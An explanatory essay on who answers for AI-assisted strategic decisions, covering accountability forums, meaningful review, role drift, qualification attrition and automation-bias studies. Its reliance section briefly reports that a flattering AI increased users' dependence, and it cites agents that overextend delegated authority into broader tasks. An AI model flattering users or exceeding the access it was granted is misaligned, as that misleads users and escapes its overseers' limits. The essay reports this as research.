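# Human accountability for AI-assisted strategic decisions

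## What does it mean for a person to answer for an AI-assisted decision?

Human accountability for AI-assisted decisions concerns who must explain a decision and face its consequences when software has done much of the analysis. Companies, hospitals and public bodies use AI systems to gather evidence, compare options and recommend a course of action. Many of them require a person to approve the output before it takes effect, an arrangement called a human in the loop. How much protection that approval gives depends on what the person knew, what they could have changed, and who can question them later.

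A hypothetical manufacturer is deciding whether to move production from its present supplier to a new one. An AI system collects price quotations, delivery records and financial filings for each candidate and ranks the options, including staying with the present supplier. An analyst summarizes the results in a short paper, which the heads of finance, operations and legal affairs and the chief executive all approve. These four recorded approvals, or sign-offs, come between the ranking and a contract that will bind the company for years.

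### What makes a decision strategic, and hard to check

Moving production to another supplier is a strategic decision because it commits large resources under uncertainty, is costly to reverse and shows its results late. Management scholars don't agree on a definition of the term. The textbook chapter *Defining Strategic Decisions* quotes a 1976 definition by Henry Mintzberg and colleagues, based on how important the actions, resources or precedents are, but objects that importance is subjective. *What Makes a Decision Strategic?* (Leiblein, Reuer and Zenger, 2018) looks instead at how a choice depends on the firm's other current choices, the choices of other firms and later choices. The supplier move has all three links. It changes how much stock the company must hold, the old supplier may sell its freed capacity to a competitor, and the company will have different options next year once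 the tooling has gone.

*Designing Decision Rights for AI* (2026), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Center for Information Systems Research, offers a more practical way to sort business decisions. Drawing on thirty interviews with executives at nine companies, it classifies them by risk and by ambiguity, meaning how far the data leave the answer unsettled. Strategic decisions are high on both. At One New Zealand, a telecommunications company, an AI agent analyses network data and recommends how to manage power use, but people make the decision. It trades reliability against cost and customer experience, and more data will not settle how much reliability a given saving is worth.

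Approving a loan or reading a scan differs from making a strategic decision because people can check the results over many similar cases. A lender handles thousands of broadly similar applications under a written standard and finds out, within months or a few years, which borrowers stopped paying. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI tool that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. A missed haemorrhage can kill, but the question of whether there is bleeding has a correct answer. Software can log the diagnoses, a senior radiologist can audit them, and a safety officer can watch for falling accuracy over many patients.

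The manufacturer's chief executive has little of this to go on. Eisenhardt and Zbaracki's 1992 review defines strategic decisions as infrequent, according to AcaWiki's summary, *Strategic decision making*, so the company may have made only two or three comparable moves, or none. The results arrive years later and also depend on exchange rates and luck. Nobody sees how the rejected option would have turned out. Two sensible directors can also disagree about the same results because one cares more about cost and the other about resilience.

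Kahneman and Klein, psychologists from rival schools, concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that the quality of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit, for instance, could spot infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. By contrast, when Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training as a young army psychologist, he felt sure he could predict how they would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had negligible validity, but he continued to feel certain even after learning this.

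Klein and Kahneman differ on how far to trust executives' intuition. In McKinsey's *Strategic decisions: when can you trust your gut?*, an interview with both men, Klein said that market entry, acquisitions and research investments are not highly predictable environments but have enough structure to make an executive's intuition worth hearing. Kahneman was warier, especially when the problem is nearly unique. On either view, an approver's comfort with an AI system's supplier ranking is weak evidence that the ranking is sound. The system's record is also of limited help, because there are so few past decisions to score it on.

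Richard Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, suggests that when outcomes come late, people may have to test the assumptions and the quality of the evidence in the near term. The manufacturer can find out today whether the price quotations are current and whether anyone has visited the new plant, even though it cannot yet know whether the move will pay off in four years.

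### The decision episode

Those checks have to happen at some point, and the moment of signature is usually a poor time for them. Hill's unit of analysis is the "consequential decision episode" (here shortened to "decision episode"), the period in which people frame a problem, evaluate possible responses, make an authorised commitment and can later reconsider the reasons for it. MIT CISR's briefing similarly divides decisions into framing, acting and learning.

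In the supplier case, the episode begins when somebody writes the request to the AI system. Asking it to "find us a cheaper supplier" rather than "should we move production at all?" already settles part of the decision. The episode then includes the ranking, the analyst's paper and the four sign-offs, and continues for as long as the company can still revisit its reasons, perhaps until the first contract review. By the time the chief executive opens the paper, earlier steps have fixed which suppliers to consider and how heavily to weigh price. Some of the original doubts and conditions may also have been lost as the analysis was shortened, which Hill calls qualification attrition. His article builds a theory from existing research, and nobody has yet tested its propositions, but the definition of the episode does not depend on whether they are true.

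### Four meanings of "responsible"

Ask who is responsible for the supplier move and the answer depends on which of several things the questioner means.

Authority is the recognised power to make, change or refuse a decision. The chief executive has this power, but the analyst does not, even if the analyst's wording heavily influenced the result. Accountability is the duty to explain the decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. Moral responsibility is about whether a person deserves praise or blame. Legal liability is what someone can be made to pay or suffer under the law, and it varies by country and branch of law. Hill distinguishes all four and also separates managerial from professional accountability. The head of legal affairs, for example, answers to the company as a manager and to the profession as a lawyer.

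Philosophers commonly tie moral responsibility to control and knowledge. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set out three conditions: the person must have the power to make a causal difference, know enough about the situation, and have self-control, meaning the ability to choose any available course and carry it through. They caution against treating these conditions as a legal definition.

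Suppose the new supplier depends on a single subcontractor that is close to bankruptcy. The AI system's evidence included this fact, but the analyst's paper left it out. If the head of finance had no way of knowing, then on this account they are not morally responsible for missing it. The board may still demand an explanation of the sign-off, and the company may still owe its customers compensation for late deliveries. The case is harder if the head of finance could have asked for the underlying evidence but didn't bother. Read literally, the three conditions would excuse them because they didn't know, but most people would still hold them responsible.

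Approvers seem sensitive to whether they had a real choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. Although this is evidence about how people feel rather than what they deserve, it suggests that an organisation that asks people to approve decisions without giving them a real choice may weaken the sense of ownership it hopes the approvals will create.

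A person can also be blamed for a system over which they had little influence. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position the moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Hill draws on the idea to warn that a theory centred on executives should not become an excuse for piling blame on whoever signed.

### Accountability as a relation

Accountability is the loosest of these words in everyday use. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, compared it to a dustbin full of good intentions and defined it much more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

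In the manufacturer's case, the chief executive is the actor and the board of directors is the forum. A year after the move, deliveries start to fail. The chief executive has to tell the board what the company decided and on what evidence. The directors can then ask why the ranking gave so little weight to the new supplier's delivery record. Finally, they reach a view. They may cut a bonus or reverse the policy, or they may conclude that the decision was sound and the company unlucky, because Bovens does not assume that a forum is there to find fault.

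Scholars have disputed whether the possibility of consequences belongs in the definition of accountability. Bovens holds that it does, because it distinguishes being held to account from merely supplying information. The consequences need not follow in a given case, and they can be informal, such as damaging publicity. He avoids the word "sanction" because it would exclude bodies like ombudsmen, many of whom cannot punish anyone but still get people redress. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction for AI. They say that a written decision record makes people answerable, but that accountability requires that the explanation can lead to correction, remedy, institutional change or a penalty.

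The narrow definition of accountability excludes several related practices. If the manufacturer posts the AI system's ranking on its intranet, that is transparency, but no particular forum has to examine the ranking. Asking factory staff for their views before the decision is consultation. A standing order never to rely on a single supplier is control, which Bovens treats as a wider category that includes accountability as one of many forms. Accountability concerns past conduct, although people who expect to be questioned often adjust their conduct in advance.

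An AI system cannot easily fill the actor's role. It can produce an explanation of its ranking on request, but Hill assumes that this does not amount to occupying an accountable position, accepting evaluation or providing a remedy. He leaves open what future artificial agents might be.

Bovens wrote about European public bodies. Companies differ in having owners and fewer outside inspectors, but what he calls the problem of many hands applies equally to them. An outside forum struggles to work out who in an organisation contributed what. Bovens lists four ways to deal with this. The forum can hold the organisation itself to account, so that the manufacturer bears the penalty and no individual is singled out. It can let the chief executive take the blame for everyone. It can treat every member of the group as answerable for the whole, which Bovens thinks suits only special cases such as small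 collegiate bodies. Finally, it can judge each individual by his or her own contribution, which he considers the most morally adequate approach. For the supplier move, this last approach would mean establishing what the analyst left out, what finance and legal affairs examined, and what the chief executive asked.

### What counts as a meaningful check

A forum judges a decision after it has been made. Catching a bad recommendation before anyone acts on it requires a meaningful check, which is a review by someone with the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome. Researchers from several disciplines have arrived at similar criteria.

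Sterz and colleagues say that a person overseeing an AI system is effective if they meet the three conditions of moral responsibility and also have fitting intentions, meaning they want to reduce the risk. Gaube and colleagues break oversight into more specific requirements. The relevant information must be available, the reviewer must notice it, interpret it correctly and be able to intervene, and intervention must be feasible at that moment. Rosenbacke and colleagues add independence as a requirement.

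Apply this to the head of operations, who has the supplier paper on the desk.

An executive first needs to know the premises that matter and the limitations that remain unresolved, for example that the ranking holds only if demand stays above a certain level. Hill does not expect the executive to reconstruct every operation of a model. Reviewers also need competence, so that the head of operations, for instance, can see that the proposed changeover period is too short for a factory of that kind. Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their formal definition because it helps a person to meet the conditions without being one of them, but a company choosing its reviewers can ignore the distinction. Finally, reviewers need time, which a company can easily take away by circulating the paper the evening before the meeting.

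Appearances are most misleading when it comes to authority. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", choices that only seem to make a difference, like a stop button that is not connected to anything. If the manufacturer has already given its old supplier notice, the head of operations can refuse to sign, but the refusal changes nothing. A refusal that would be expensive is still a real option, though Gaube and colleagues reasonably include the harm to budgets and reputations among the factors that determine whether people intervene. Problems with a reviewer's intentions can be harder to notice. For example, a reviewer whose bonus depends on the savings from the move has a reason not to examine it too closely.

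Each of these conditions comes in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues do not say how much of each is enough for a given decision. The lists also do not show that reviewers who meet the conditions will catch errors, which experiments would have to test. The lists can still be used to identify reviews that have little chance of working. Gaube and colleagues consider the gravest failure to be an arrangement that gives people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm, because it creates an illusion of human control.

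A reviewer who has the information but lacks the authority can still escalate the doubt to someone who can change or stop the decision. Escalation helps only if it happens in time. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that any irreversible decision can be controlled only before the point of no return. For the manufacturer, that point may be the day the old supplier dismantles its production line.

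### Role drift, diffuse sign-off and single-point responsibility

A process can lose its meaningful checks while its paperwork stays the same. *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships* (Jadad, 2026) describes a range of working arrangements. In the Centaur, a person frames the problem, directs the work and keeps the final say. In the Minotaur, the AI system's output largely determines the result, and people supervise, handle exceptions or carry the formal accountability. Organisations can slide from the first towards the second as the system becomes more capable and people challenge it less, even though people still hold the same titles, sit on the same committees and sign off on decisions. This gradual, undeclared change can be called "role drift": the AI system moves from advising to effectively deciding, and the person is left to approve the result. Jadad's framework is conceptual,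 and he has not measured how often the slide occurs.

"Diffuse sign-off" describes approval spread over several people so that none of them clearly owns the decision. The manufacturer's four signatures could easily become diffuse sign-off if finance assumes that operations has examined the new plant, and operations assumes that the chief executive has weighed the whole decision. Even two people can create this problem. When Gaube and colleagues tried their planning template on a hiring system, writing down the roles exposed a risk that responsibility would diffuse across the two people formally appointed to oversee it. They say that spreading oversight is often necessary, provided that each person has an explicit task.

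"Single-point responsibility" is the rule that exactly one named person answers for a given decision. The phrase has a longer history in construction. The Associated General Contractors (AGC), a US trade body, uses "single point of responsibility" for contracts under which one entity answers for both design and building, so the client does not have to settle disputes between architect and builder. That entity is usually a firm, whereas Rosenbacke and colleagues require a person and rule out a committee, a function or a job title. In Bovens's terms, the rule is closer to having one person answer for everyone than to judging each person by their own contribution, although the person named need not be the most senior. The manufacturer could name its head of operations and still require the other three to sign, and the board would know whom to question first.

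## How does AI advice become the decision?

An AI system's advice can become the decision without anyone choosing to give the system more power. At the manufacturer, this could happen in small, convenient steps. The system shortens the list of suppliers, people start using it for jobs nobody tested it on, and eventually anyone who disagrees with it has to explain why, even though the same four executives still sign off.

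### Choosing what the approver sees

Suppose the AI system finds forty possible suppliers and the analyst asks it for the best five. The executives will compare those five and probably spend most of the meeting on the top one. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an opinion article by the business executive Tony Bader, describes the same pattern among recruiters, credit officers and procurement directors. By the time they approve anything, the system has ranked the options, summarized the evidence and presented one recommendation as the default. Bader says people accept the recommendation because it is clear, challenging it takes extra work, and the deadline is close.

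The order of human and AI steps affects which errors people can catch. *Is Strategic Decision-Making Still Human?* (Okeke and Abel, 2026) reviewed 62 publications and sorted strategic decisions by how organisations combine these steps. In a "human-dominant" structure, the AI system only advises. The main danger is complacency, because executives may rely on the system's numbers while still talking as if the judgement were their own. In an "AI-to-human" sequence, the system screens a large set of options and people choose from those that remain. If the system wrongly rejects a good supplier, the people choosing never see it and can't correct the error.

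A "human-to-AI" sequence reverses this. The executives might pick three suppliers they know and ask the system to find the best terms and volumes for each. They keep control of the framing, but over time they may lose the ability to question the system's analysis. In the last type, "aggregated" governance, people and the AI system judge separately and a rule combines their judgements. Deep Knowledge Ventures, an investment firm, gave an AI system called VITAL a formal vote on its investment committee, although Okeke and Abel note that people often cite the case as signalling. Combining judgements can reduce error if people and the system make different mistakes. It also lets everyone defend themselves by citing the balanced process when a decision goes wrong.

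In practice, the manufacturer's process is an AI-to-human sequence, although it looks human-dominant because four executives approve the result. Whoever sets the criteria in such a sequence holds much of the power. If the system rejects any firm with less than five years of accounts, an analyst or a software vendor may have chosen that rule, and the board may never hear of it.

Okeke and Abel also cite Raisch and Krakowski's (2021) argument that projects presented as collaboration between people and AI tend to move towards automation. But 35 of the 62 publications they reviewed are conceptual papers or reviews, and many of the concrete cases come from lending, welfare and medicine. The review is therefore more useful for identifying the risks than for showing how often company boards face them.

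The role an organisation gives the system can also change the advice. Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (*Who Does What?*, 2026) identified 17 recurring ways of dividing roles between people and language models in 113 papers, then compared them on clinical diagnostic cases. They found that the choice of role could influence both the model's outputs and the resulting decisions. A manufacturer that asks for a ranking of suppliers may therefore get different advice from one that asks for objections to its preferred supplier.

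### Trusting a tool for a new job

Hill describes a second route, in which permission for a limited use silently becomes authority for a broader one. A company might start treating a summarization tool as an independent verifier, or use a forecast built on past sales to justify entering a new market.

Imagine that the manufacturer first adopted its AI system to summarize supplier documents. The summaries were good, so the analyst began asking the system whether the documents contradicted each other. Later, the head of operations reads "no inconsistencies found" and assumes that someone has verified the new plant's capacity. But the system has only compared the supplier's own documents with each other, and its good summaries are little evidence that the plant can deliver.

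*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists a similar problem, "overextension of delegated authority", among the ways people's dealings with AI agents fail. A user grants an agent access or decision rights for one task, and the agent then uses them in later, broader activities.

Organisations can also widen an AI system's role openly. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interviewee discussing the energy industry wanted to keep people in the loop at the start and then "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that people at the leading AI developers still set the broad direction of research and make the consequential go/no-go decisions, but that these companies may soon begin delegating such choices to AI agents. Unlike role drift, a declared handover gives people an occasion to ask what justifies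 that confidence, and to object.

### When disagreement needs a defence

For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers who regularly used AI systems in healthcare, finance or management, and found that the systems served in three roles.

In healthcare, AI flagged anomalies or suggested diagnoses, and clinicians made the final decision. Evaluating and overriding the output was an ordinary part of their work. In finance, underwriting systems decided whether to approve or refuse loans, and bank staff had to explain the results to customers. One loan officer described two friends in very similar situations and could not explain why one got a loan and the other didn't.

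In the third group, AI acted as a manager. Some of these systems assigned shifts or allocated resources, and supervisors checked that staff complied. Others only made recommendations, but these became the expected course of action. Following the system required little explanation, whereas a recruiting director said that picking a different option "feels like the decision that needs defending".

The recruiting director's position is closest to that of the manufacturer's executives, because the director could formally choose otherwise. The head of finance mildly prefers the second-ranked supplier, but would have to answer personally for that choice if the supplier failed. If the first-ranked supplier failed, the head of finance would have followed the same process as everyone else. A cautious executive therefore has a reason to sign even without being persuaded by the ranking.

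Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability–authority asymmetry" for cases in which workers remain accountable for outcomes after some or all authority has shifted to an AI system. This resembles the moral crumple zone, except that the worker may only have to explain the outcome, not take the blame for it. The researchers interviewed only five or six people in each field about arrangements already in place, so the study documents three positions an AI system can occupy but not the movement from one to another. That movement might go unnoticed because organisations often introduced the systems to improve productivity or coordination, and the workers' own role emerged only afterwards.

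### Losing the ability to form a separate view

An executive who distrusts the ranking needs someone who can produce an alternative. Vsevolod Shabad, a former chief information security officer, argues that automation gradually removes such people. In *The three-year test* (2026), he describes skilled staff moving from doing analysis to reviewing recommendations, and newcomers learning the tool without learning the reasoning it replaced. The people who remember why an unusual contract clause exists eventually retire. An analyst who has only edited AI rankings may never learn things that comparing suppliers by hand can teach, such as that quoted delivery times are usually optimistic.

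Shabad suggests asking whether a senior leader could explain and defend a three-year-old decision without documents or preparation. Many executives would have failed this demanding test before AI. He bases his account on professional experience and on cases such as the Danske Bank scandal, in which AI wasn't the issue. Okeke and Abel cite industry accounts of financial risk committees that treated model outputs as definitive until a crisis exposed their weaknesses. Hill says more cautiously that people's capacity to evaluate AI output may weaken when they repeatedly accept it without checking its grounds against later evidence, and he leaves the long-term effects as a research question.

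### How conditions disappear on the way up

The executives could resist all of these pressures and still approve a decision on inadequate grounds, a possibility that Hill's theory of qualification attrition addresses. In his example, an analysis finds with moderate confidence that an option performs best if demand remains above a certain level and a particular supplier remains available. By the time this finding reaches the approver, it has been reduced to a statement that the analysis has identified the optimal option.

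At the manufacturer, the AI system might report with moderate confidence that the new supplier ranks first if demand stays above 80,000 units a year and the supplier's subcontractor stays solvent. The analyst has one page, and writes that the supplier "ranks first on current demand forecasts". This is true, but it leaves out the subcontractor and mentions demand without giving the threshold. The head of finance adds a covering note saying that the analysis supports the move. On the chief executive's agenda, the item reads "Approve transfer to best supplier". Nobody has lied or made an obvious mistake, but the chief executive doesn't know to ask what happens at 70,000 units, because the paper doesn't include the threshold.

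Hill defines qualification attrition as the loss, weakening or obscuring of content that bears on whether a commitment is justified. That content includes assumptions, uncertainty, the origin of the evidence, dependencies, dissent and conditions. He distinguishes attrition from shortening, since a one-line summary such as "Choose the new supplier unless demand falls below 80,000" keeps a vital condition that a two-hundred-page report can bury. An earlier theory of information compression, by Watson and colleagues (2022), concerns how much variation in information survives, whereas Hill focuses on whether the qualifications survive.

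This loss creates what Hill calls the formation–authorisation gap, the difference between the grounds that a justified commitment needs and those that the approver can obtain, understand and challenge. The approver needs all three abilities. The demand threshold might be in an appendix that the chief executive never receives, or appear as a statistic that the head of legal affairs can't interpret. It might also be clear but arrive too late for anyone to question it.

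The size of the gap depends on who is approving. The analyst, who read the original output, may have almost no gap, while the chief executive has a large one. The gap also depends on what information reaches the approver, not on whether anyone can see inside the AI model. It can be small even for a forecast from an opaque model, if the approver gets a usable account of its limitations and past errors. But when only the analyst sees the explanation for a ranking, the approver's gap is large, however complete that explanation is.

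Two of Hill's propositions cover this part of the theory, and two others concern remedies. The first is that more qualification attrition produces a larger gap, even when every contributor is competent. The second is that a larger gap makes an organisation more likely to act on inadequate grounds, even if the analysis is just as good and people's reliance on it is just as appropriate. The second is more important because, if a gap did harm only when the analysis was poor or the trust misplaced, those older explanations would be enough.

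The theory is conceptual and untested, and Hill says the mechanism predates AI. Human analysts and managers have long removed caveats and conditions from advice before it reaches a board. Hill suggests that AI could worsen the problem by producing more intermediate documents, producing them faster, and making them look more finished. It is still unclear whether an AI system drops more qualifications than a hurried human assistant does.

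Evidence from neighbouring fields is mixed. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) measured how expressions of uncertainty changed when a language model condensed transcripts of Japanese medical videos. Conversational hedges tended to disappear, but formal ones did not show the same decline. A summary might therefore lose a speaker's audible hesitation but keep the word "may". *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a language model interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. This closely resembles qualification attrition, but it began with the human researchers who wrote the abstracts. Neither study involved an approver or a business decision.

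A direct test would be fairly easy to set up. Hill proposes collecting successive versions of a recommendation and recording which qualifications each one keeps, weakens or removes. Researchers could then ask the approvers for the main reasons behind the decision and compare their answers with the original analysis. In an experiment, everyone would get a recommendation based on the same analysis, but only some would see its conditions and uncertainties. The comparison should include ordinary human summaries. If approvers who didn't see the qualifications made equally well-justified commitments, that would count against the second proposition. Hill accepts that if his concepts explain nothing beyond existing ones, his article should count as a synthesis, not a new theory.

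### Does reliance grow with use?

To show that role drift happens, researchers need to follow the same people over time. The most relevant study comes from software. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents in public software projects, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments attached to the code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of reviewing experience to 0.79 in the last tenth.

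In January 2025, reviewers in these projects approved AI-written changes less often than human-written ones (30.7% against 37.8%), but by June they approved the AI-written changes about 10 percentage points more often. General leniency does not seem to explain this shift. The typical size of the AI-written changes stayed flat, so reviewers weren't just getting smaller changes to review.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, meaning that reviewers inspect less closely after repeated good experiences. They emphasise that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. However, improving code would produce much the same pattern, because reviewers who find fewer faults have less to comment on. The AI agents received updates during the period, and the study did not directly measure code quality. Reviewers also varied, with 52% becoming more approving,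 28% becoming less so, and the rest not changing. The study shows that people's behaviour shifted with experience, but not that their judgement got worse.

Studies of ordinary chatbot users show a broadly similar pattern. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants' measured rate of agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5% over a month, while their independent thinking stayed at around 7%. However, they also questioned the AI somewhat more by the end. Participants in *Tailored to you* (2026) came to see a chatbot as more competent and useful over successive sessions. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year and found that their self-rated dependence on AI rose while both their positive and negative attitudes towards it weakened.

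Reliance on AI also need not grow steadily. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a three-week study of personal advice with 1,364 participants, users of a flattering AI were more inclined than users of a neutral one to seek the AI's advice relative to that of friends and family. The difference appeared early and then persisted. Errors may not reverse a habit once it has formed. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), an ethnographic study, many users did not see consequential AI failures as reasons to cut back, because they felt the technology let them do more overall.

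Other evidence compares people with different amounts of experience using AI. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that frequent users of generative AI relied more on its advice once they had it, but this may be because people inclined to rely on AI use it more. Anthropic, an AI company, studied users of its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users gave it greater autonomy, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They may have moved from approving every step to watching for trouble, which is not obviously weaker supervision.

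None of these studies followed executives through a series of strategic decisions, and researchers have described role drift better than they have measured it. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), which asked people how much authority they would give AI in hypothetical situations, says that longitudinal research is needed to learn whether they keep those limits after delegation goes well. A useful study would ask executives to record their own choice before seeing the AI ranking, and track over several years how often they changed it after seeing the ranking and how often they no longer had a view to record.

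### When handing over more is right

If the AI system is better at the task, growing reliance may be a sensible response to experience. Hill does not assume that people outperform AI. He cites two studies by Doshi and colleagues (2025) in which individual AI evaluations of business models could be inconsistent or biased, but combined evaluations came closer to experts' rankings. Agreement with experts is a reason to take the advice seriously, although it does not show that the business models would succeed commercially.

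Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, offers a formal way to think about the choice. In his model, a strategist, either human or AI, forms a view about a decision that belongs to a manager. With "control", the strategist simply imposes that view. With "influence", the strategist announces it and the manager may or may not follow. Let *a* be the probability that the AI system's choice is correct, *m* the probability that the manager's own choice is correct, and *r* the probability that the manager follows the AI system. Under influence, the probability of a correct choice is:

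*r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *m*

Gans gives illustrative numbers for two decisions. In supply-chain optimization, where data are plentiful, the AI system is right with probability 0.9 and the manager with probability 0.8, and the manager follows the advice 85% of the time. The formula gives a 0.885 probability of a right decision, so giving the system full control would add only 0.015. For entering a new market, the AI system is right with probability 0.7 and the manager with probability 0.6, and the manager follows the advice 40% of the time. The probability of a right decision is then 0.64, and full control would add 0.06. Formal authority therefore matters least where people already accept the AI system's advice. For the market entry, Gans also assumes that a human strategist would be right with probability 0.8, compared with the AI system's 0.7, so the extra value of control doesn't justify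 choosing the system over that person.

A strategist can also help by making decisions fit together. The manufacturer's AI system may have less knowledge of factories than the head of operations but still improve the outcome by matching stock levels, transport contracts and the changeover date to one plan.

Gans concludes that people should lead where judgement matters most, with AI advising them. In intermediate cases, AI could hold formal control under human oversight. Where data are rich, AI could work mainly through influence while people keep formal control for accountability. This last arrangement would resemble the end point of role drift, since the managers would nearly always follow the system, but the organisation would have chosen it, ideally after establishing that the system was better.

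Raising *r* improves decisions if *a* is greater than *m* and makes them worse if it is smaller. Role drift raises *r* either way, so unless someone has established which is greater, nobody knows whether the drift helps or harms decisions. The formula also assumes that managers are equally likely to follow good and bad advice, although the main purpose of a human check is to catch the bad advice. A reviewer who rejected mostly bad recommendations could do better than either the manager or the AI system alone.

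Gans calls the paper a thought experiment and admits that its division between data-driven machines and intuitive people extrapolates from stereotypes. The paper dates from April 2025, and a more capable system could shift that division. A company could estimate *a* and *m* for routine purchasing from hundreds of past orders, but the manufacturer has too few comparable decisions to estimate them for moving its production.

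## Do people catch errors in AI advice when tested?

Gans's formula treats managers as equally likely to follow good and bad advice. Experiments can test whether people do better than that, because the researchers choose beforehand which advice will be wrong. Reviewers have corrected anywhere from less than a tenth to well over half of the wrong outputs, depending on the task and the people.

### Counting what a reviewer catches

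Suppose an AI system makes 200 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer rejects 10 of the wrong ones and 9 of the right ones. The override rate, the share of all recommendations that the reviewer rejects or changes, is 19 out of 200, or 9.5%. The catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects or corrects, is 10 out of 20, or 50%. Approval software can log the override rate, but nobody can calculate the catch rate without knowing which recommendations were wrong.

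Someone who rejected 9.5% of the recommendations at random would catch about 2 of the 20 errors. All four reviewers below have the same override rate. The last column assumes that rejecting a wrong recommendation leads to the right decision and rejecting a right one leads to a wrong decision.

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | Right outputs rejected (of 180) | Catch rate | Right decisions (of 200) |
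|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects only wrong outputs | 19 | 0 | 95% | 199 |
| The reviewer described above | 10 | 9 | 50% | 181 |
| Rejects at random | about 2 | about 17 | about 10% | about 165 |
| Rejects only right outputs | 0 | 19 | 0% | 161 |

The override rate alone therefore can't show that anyone is checking, and the catch rate alone can't show how much the checking helps. The AI system was right 180 times without review, and a reviewer who catches half of its errors raises that to only 181.

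Let *a* be the share of AI outputs that are right, *c* the catch rate, and *f* the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects. The share of right decisions after review is:

*a* × (1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*) × *c*

Review raises accuracy only if *c*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). When the system is right 90% of the time, the reviewer has to reject wrong outputs at more than nine times the rate of right ones. The reviewer in the example rejects 50% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones, a ratio of ten, so the gain is small. For a system that is right 99% of the time, the ratio would have to exceed 99. A reviewer who raises accuracy today could therefore lower it once the system improves, even if they remain just as careful. But this calculation weights every mistake equally. If each error caught would have lost the manufacturer a factory, and each wrong rejection causes a week's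 delay, the reviewer is well worth having.

Override rates can be very low in practice. Officials in Catalonia disagree with RisCanvi, a system that estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending, 3.2% of the time, according to figures cited in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024). Only 18% of the people RisCanvi classes as high risk go on to reoffend. These figures don't establish that the officials approve almost anything, because the 3.2% isn't limited to high-risk ratings, and a high-risk rating isn't necessarily wrong if the prisoner doesn't reoffend. But the officials can have caught errors in at most 3.2% of ratings, so if more than that were wrong, they missed some.

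### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that people discount information that contradicts the machine, and that the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. It describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people could correct suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and when they already thought well of AI.

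*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. They corrected wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced readers did, but still misrated more than half of those mammograms, either by following the suggestion or by making some other error.

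Training people to use AI doesn't remove the bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with doctors in Pakistan, who could consult the AI or ignore it. According to AI-Rx, a medical newsletter, doctors who received error-free suggestions from ChatGPT averaged 84.9% accuracy over six cases, while those whose suggestions contained planted errors in three of the cases averaged 73.3%. If those three cases account for the whole difference, accuracy on them was about 23 points lower.

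These experiments test whether people notice a bad answer. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, which appeared in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, also tested whether they notice that the whole system has stopped working. Neely (2026) summarises it in *A human in the loop is not a control*. An AI system helped 48 physicians classify heart sounds, and the researchers lowered its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally zero. In the last block, they also deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

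All the advice in the last block was wrong, so every correct answer there meant that a physician had rejected the AI system's advice. By that measure, the physicians caught about 58% of the errors, a higher rate than even the experienced mammogram readers achieved. But most of them did not conclude that the system had got worse. Only 12.5% said so unprompted, and only 37.5% did when asked directly. An executive might likewise correct several odd figures in an AI-written supplier paper without questioning the rest.

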